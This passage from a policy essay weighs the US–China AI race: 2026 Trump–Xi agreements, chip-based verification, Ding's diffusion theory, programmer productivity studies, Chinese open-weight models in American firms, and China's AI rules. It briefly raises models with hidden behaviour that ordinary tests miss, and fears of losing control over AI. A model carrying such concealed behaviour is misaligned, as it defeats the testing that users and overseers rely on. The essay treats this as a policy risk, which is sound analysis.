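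Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards at their summit in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Graylin thinks the two sides were looking for ways to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, who are a danger to both countries. The threat of retaliation gives a government a reason not to attack another country's power grid, but he points out that a terrorist may not care about retaliation.

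By September there was some progress. Bessent met China's Vice Premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. In the same week Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Before meeting Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and spoke instead of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that when the summit ended on 26 September, both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications.

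The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) summed up their public positions, which had barely changed. In private they apparently went further than Biden and Xi had. Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement covers much more than nuclear weapons, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. An officer who approved a list of 200 targets in ten minutes would count as involved, even if he had not judged any of them.

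The two countries reached these agreements despite Trump's public hostility to AI diplomacy. A working communication channel could stop either country from mistaking a criminal's attack for one by the other's government. The agreements do not limit how fast either country develops AI.

### How an agreement could be verified

In the two-country game, trust matters because neither side can see what the other is doing. Inspection could replace some of that trust. Amodei told the Security Council that countries should start with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems for checking each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system.

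Some agreements need little checking because breaking them brings no advantage. Graylin suggests that machines that can assemble dangerous viruses and proteins should block the production of known threats, and says that nearly all of these machines come from China or the United States. Neither government gains if a terrorist in its own country gets hold of one. A rule requiring human involvement in military decisions would be much harder to enforce. Inspectors could not tell from outside whether a person had approved a drone strike, and an army under pressure would be tempted to leave the decision to software.

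A limit on the training of frontier models falls between these cases, because training takes a great many chips. If governments moved those chips into monitored data centres, as *The Closing Window* proposes, inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, suggested having chips occasionally save a record of the model they were working on. The developer would later give inspectors an account of the whole training run, and they would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the results matched the records.

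Inspectors could usually detect cheating on declared chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose a country secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 declared chips for a forbidden training run. If inspectors picked 300 chips at random, and each check reliably exposed misuse, the chance of missing all the misused chips would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. These checks would not reveal an undeclared data centre, so governments would also need chip sales records, satellite pictures and information on electricity use. The two countries would also have to protect military and commercial secrets from each other's inspectors.

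Inspections can be useful even if they take months to catch cheating. If the United States were seven months ahead and could discover a secret Chinese project within three, it could start racing again before it lost the lead. China would have less protection, because if America cheated, China would fall further behind during those three months and find it harder to recover. Beijing might therefore insist on stricter inspections than Washington did, or refuse an agreement that left it permanently second.

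### The sceptics' case

Sceptics think such agreements will fail because governments can hide better training methods more easily than chips. A country that found a better method could get more from the chips it was allowed to use. Laboratories in both countries already keep their strongest models private. China's government also controls its press and courts far more tightly than America's does, so a Chinese engineer who knew about a secret project would have fewer safe ways to expose it.

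They can also point to broken promises. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 ban. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that their governments would not support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. Chinese intrusions into American companies fell for a while, but by late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement. Graylin's condition for a hotline, that both sides pick up, can also be hard to meet. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and Beijing declined.

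The two-country game gives sceptics another reason for doubt. Racing is the best choice for a government unless it believes the risk of disaster is high enough, and the two governments may disagree about that risk. If Washington puts it at 40 per cent and Beijing at 5 per cent, China does best by racing whatever America does. An American who believed that would be right not to rely on Chinese restraint without inspections. Beijing has the same reason to doubt a president who says his only guardrail is the Department of Justice. Shared evidence about accidents could bring the two estimates closer, so the countries have good reason to exchange information on AI incidents even while they compete.

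Emanuel Prodan, a US Air Force officer, accepts much of the sceptics' case but still argues for cooperation. In *The Code War* (2026), he writes that any pause would leave either country open to being overtaken. He also thinks that neither is likely to be able to control what it is building, and that the winner's lead would be brief. He sees an opening for cooperation because China is short of chips and the United States is short of infrastructure, and each has what the other needs. His claim about pauses is too sweeping, since American companies stopped some training for weeks in 2026 without losing the lead. It is more convincing for a pause of a year or more with no Chinese commitment in return.

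Mistrust also increases what the United States would have to concede to get that commitment. In July, China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington. An American president could offer looser controls in exchange for inspections and a limit on training, but that would give China more of the equipment it would need if it later broke the agreement. The export-control bills now attached to the defence bill would remove much of the president's power to make that offer.

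## Whether fast adoption and few rules make a country stronger

An American lead in frontier models would not by itself put AI into schools, offices and hospitals. The race argument's last premise is that Americans must also adopt AI quickly and keep rules few, because wide use makes a country stronger and rules slow adoption. The claim that wide use makes a country stronger has better support than the claim that rules slow adoption.

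### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best case for wide use in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that a rising power overtakes its rivals when it spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than they do, and that where the technology came from matters much less. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other technologies more valuable. Ding argues against leading-sector theory, which holds that the advantage goes to whichever country dominates the newest and fastest-growing industries.

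His evidence comes mainly from three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first because mechanisation spread across many of its industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity by using machine tools and interchangeable parts almost everywhere. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, yet computers spread further through the American economy, which then had a productivity boom in the 1990s. Japan is the most useful case because leading-sector theory wrongly predicts that it would have overtaken the United States.

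Ding attributes these differences to what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that help large numbers of ordinary engineers master a new technology. Examples include the evening lectures at Britain's mechanics' institutes and the computer science degrees that American universities created in the computer age. His theory favours training people over being first, and it offers little support for hurrying everyone into using a product. Ding complains that American policymakers are fixated on stopping advanced inventions from leaking to China. He also calls it self-destructive to turn away Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

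Other scholars admire the book but doubt parts of it. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects their objections and his reply. David Kang thinks Japan was never likely to catch up, because its population was too small and its governments avoided economic reform. China, with four times America's population, could match the size of the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan's economy reached 71 per cent of the size of America's in the early 1990s, compared with 65 per cent for China's today. He is right that Japan's challenge was real, but Kang's explanation of why it faded is also plausible, and three industrial revolutions are too few to rule it out.

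Daniel Drezner's objection matters more for the race argument. He doubts that any politician can plan decades ahead, which is how long Ding says it can take for a general-purpose technology to raise productivity. A lag that long also makes a few months' delay for safety testing look trivial. But AI may spread much faster than electricity did. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers so quickly and could drive its own spread. If AI systems can do the work of fitting AI into a business, a country would need fewer trained engineers, and an early start would be worth more than it was in Ding's historical cases.

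The theory also doesn't settle which country is ahead. Ding concluded in his book that the United States was better placed to spread AI, because of its software engineers and its companies' use of computing. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, cite the same book but think China may be years ahead, pointing to its factories, 18 fully automated port terminals and 260 hospitals that use DeepSeek. Counts like these can make a country look further ahead than it is. Klaassen and McDonald also write that the virtual doctors of Agent Hospital, a Tsinghua University project, treat thousands of patients a day with 93 per cent accuracy. In the original 2024 experiment, the patients were virtual too, and the 93 per cent was a score on medical exam questions.

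### Two studies of programmers

Programmers took up AI earlier and more heavily than most workers, so their output is a good place to look for the benefits of wide use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a business software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, the sets of code changes that programmers submit for colleagues to check. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

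AI may not have caused all of that increase. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. By this measure, AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred among all the developers at the same time, in early 2026, and it is impossible to tell from the data whether AI caused it. The true effect could be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

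Output barely changed when the company announced the target. It rose by about 12 per cent when a developer began using AI, and then kept rising with use. Heavy users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, although productive programmers may also use AI more. The gain was about 44 per cent in code projects begun since 2022, but about 12 per cent in older ones, too small to distinguish from chance. The weak result in older projects is discouraging for a government that hopes to raise national productivity by mandate, since many banks and public agencies run on old software.

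Human checking fell behind as the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while automated reviews spread from about 19 to 84 per cent. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but faults that take years to appear would not show up in that figure. He and colleagues regard the company as close to an ideal case because it did not limit spending on AI tools, and they treat their result as an upper bound for the industry.

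A pull request is only a piece of a program. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined the steps from writing code to releasing a product, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Developers with the full range of AI tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180 per cent and the number of projects they worked on by 50 per cent, but their finished releases rose by only 30 per cent.

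The gain shrinks because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. In a simplified version of their model, let A be the code that AI helps to write and H the human work that follows, each starting at 1, and let final output be (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25, and the equal weights are an illustrative assumption. If H stays at 1, doubling A raises final output by about 21 per cent, and no increase in A can raise it by more than about 26 per cent.

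Better AI could ease this limit by doing the later stages too, as the company's automated reviewers had begun to do. The gain could also be larger now, because both studies use data from before the summer of 2026, when Amodei says AI began to advance drastically faster.

Finished software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, most sharply on Apple's store and hardly at all on one of the others. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

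### From a firm's output to a nation's strength

Neither study compares countries. When one American app takes users from another, its owner gains but the United States may not. Chinese programmers also have capable AI assistants, so both countries can become more productive without either gaining on the other. National strength also depends on things these data don't cover, such as weapons, factories and the security of power grids. The data could miss gains as well as failures, because app stores don't record the software that companies write for their own use.

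The studies do give reason not to judge a country's strength by how many people use AI or how often. Some kinds of use might even weaken a country. He and colleagues cite research suggesting that long reliance on AI can erode programmers' skills. A school whose pupils have a chatbot do their essays and exercises adds to the adoption figures, but it may also produce fewer of the engineers who, in Ding's theory, turn a technology into national power. A school can teach pupils to understand and apply AI without using a chatbot in every lesson.

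### Chinese models in American companies

Adoption at home can also spread a rival's technology. In a November 2026 joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party examined why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to the committees, companies use the Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models, and because American developers offer no open alternative that matches them on price and performance.

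Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), and another Chinese model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and thought that replacing one it had built into a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how far the models have spread.

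The committees compare this with Huawei. Despite a congressional warning in 2012, small American phone companies bought Huawei's network equipment because it was affordable and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove and replace such equipment. The committees expect AI models to be harder to trace, because a company can download one, alter it, rename it and pass it on inside another product.

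The comparison only partly holds. Beijing cannot switch off a model that Airbnb has downloaded. Airbnb also runs its copies on servers in the United States, which the committees agree greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. The remaining dangers are hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss and dependence on the developer for the next version. The committees report that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

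Ding's theory suggests a less alarming interpretation. If a country gains strength by using a technology widely, an American company that cuts its costs with Qwen strengthens the American economy, whoever trained the model. Wei and Solingen's question about foreign dependence is a good reply, since a government can restrict what it supplies. The seriousness of that risk depends on how quickly companies could switch, and DoorDash's six months is inconvenient but not catastrophic.

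These companies did just what the race argument recommends, and the result is a problem for that argument. They adopted AI fast, with few rules about which models they could use, and chose Chinese ones because they were cheaper. The chairmen of both committees, Republicans who want the United States to beat China, responded by asking for more control. They call for American open-weight models, but also for better knowledge of which models are running where, and one set of their recommendations has the heading "Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies".

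### China's own AI rules

China began regulating AI early and has kept adding rules, so it should be falling behind if regulation makes a country lose the AI race. According to Longterm Wiki, companies that use algorithms to recommend news, videos or products have had to register those algorithms with the government since March 2022. They must also let users opt out and promote "positive energy", the Party's phrase for uplifting content. Rules that followed in January 2023 require deepfakes to be labeled and users to register their real names.

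The measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. According to *China's AI Governance*, companies must assess a service's security before launching it, moderate its content and ensure that it reflects "socialist core values". The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists of the services that have completed its filing process. The measures cover services that companies offer to the public in China, so a laboratory can train and study a model without going through this process.

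Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Some labels are visible to users, and others are embedded in the file. Platforms must check for the labels and add warnings to material they suspect is AI-generated, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Sept. 2)* (2025). In a campaign against AI misuse, authorities removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

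Much of China's AI regulation is censorship. A 2024 technical standard for security assessments lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates socialist core values, such as incitement to overthrow the state. It requires developers to keep a bank of questions that their models should refuse, and to ensure that the models refuse at least 95 per cent of them. When Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed the dangers of AI in September 2026, he put threats to political and ideological security first, ahead of cyberattacks and espionage. Gardels (2026), in *Why China Will Rule AI*, quotes the list and concludes that in China, aligning AI with humans means aligning it with the Party.

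Other parts of the rules protect ordinary people. The campaign Xinhua describes also targeted impersonation and content harmful to children, and the Carnegie Endowment traces the deepfake rules to public alarm over face-swapping videos. Many American legislators want similar protections. The rules do much less about the loss of control that Amodei fears, since a model can pass a test of political obedience and still be good at hacking.

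Chinese courts are also more lenient than Graylin implied when he said that AI companies there are liable for the harm they cause. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that, under an opinion from the Supreme People's Court, the provider of a generative AI service is liable for harm only if it was at fault, though the court is stricter about robots.

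Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier under these rules, so a country with many AI rules need not fall far behind. Nobody knows how close they would be without the rules, though, and the rules mostly restrict what models tell the Chinese public rather than how they are trained. An American law that required months of safety tests before release could delay a developer more than China's filters do. Gardels thinks open societies are at a disadvantage because they cannot agree on any control over AI, while the Party can impose it. He underrates how democracies have handled other dangerous technologies, but his fear contradicts the race argument about which country its rules will weaken.

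### Trust, safeguards and compliance costs

Klaassen and McDonald argue that safeguards would speed adoption in the West because people avoid technology they do not trust. They cite the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey in which 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. The gap is too large to dismiss, but some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes. The question is also broad, since someone can trust AI to translate a menu but not to diagnose a tumour.

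Klaassen and McDonald attribute the higher trust in China to rapid improvements in daily life, whereas Americans associate new technology with stagnant wages, gambling sites and insecure work. If this explanation is right, China's stricter rules may not be the reason for the gap, and independent testing alone would not close it. The programmes Klaassen and McDonald propose to help workers whom AI displaces might do more.

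Distrust does not always stop people from using AI either. He and his colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which more than 70 per cent of software developers reported using it daily. Developers can check the output and discard it, which a patient or a loan applicant usually can't. Trust probably matters most where people cannot judge the result, and in politics, where distrustful voters can block a data centre. This fits Frazier and Rozenshtein's point that companies may hesitate to use unchecked models, since a hospital that buys an AI system has no easy way to test it for hidden flaws.

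Evidence that rules slow firms is more direct, though it comes from privacy law. A 2022 paper by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps on Google's store and found that the European Union's data protection regulation drove out about a third of them and that the number of new apps then fell by half. Many of the lost apps would never have found an audience, but developers often cannot tell in advance which apps will. The regulation applied to small developers as well as large ones. A safety test for frontier models would apply to a handful of rich companies and create no paperwork for a clinic that uses their products, so it should slow adoption less. A rule that made every clinic document each use of AI would be closer to the European case.

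A safeguard can speed adoption overall if it adds enough confidence to make up for the delay it causes. Suppose that without a rule, a tenth of the hospitals not yet using an AI system adopt it each quarter. A safety test postpones the start by one quarter but raises that share to 15 per cent. After three quarters, about 28 per cent of hospitals would be using the tested system, compared with 27 per cent without the rule, and the advantage would keep growing for some time. If the test raised the share only to 11 per cent, catching up would take almost three years. Klaassen and McDonald do not estimate how much confidence a test would add, and politicians who warn that rules will give China the lead rarely estimate the delay.
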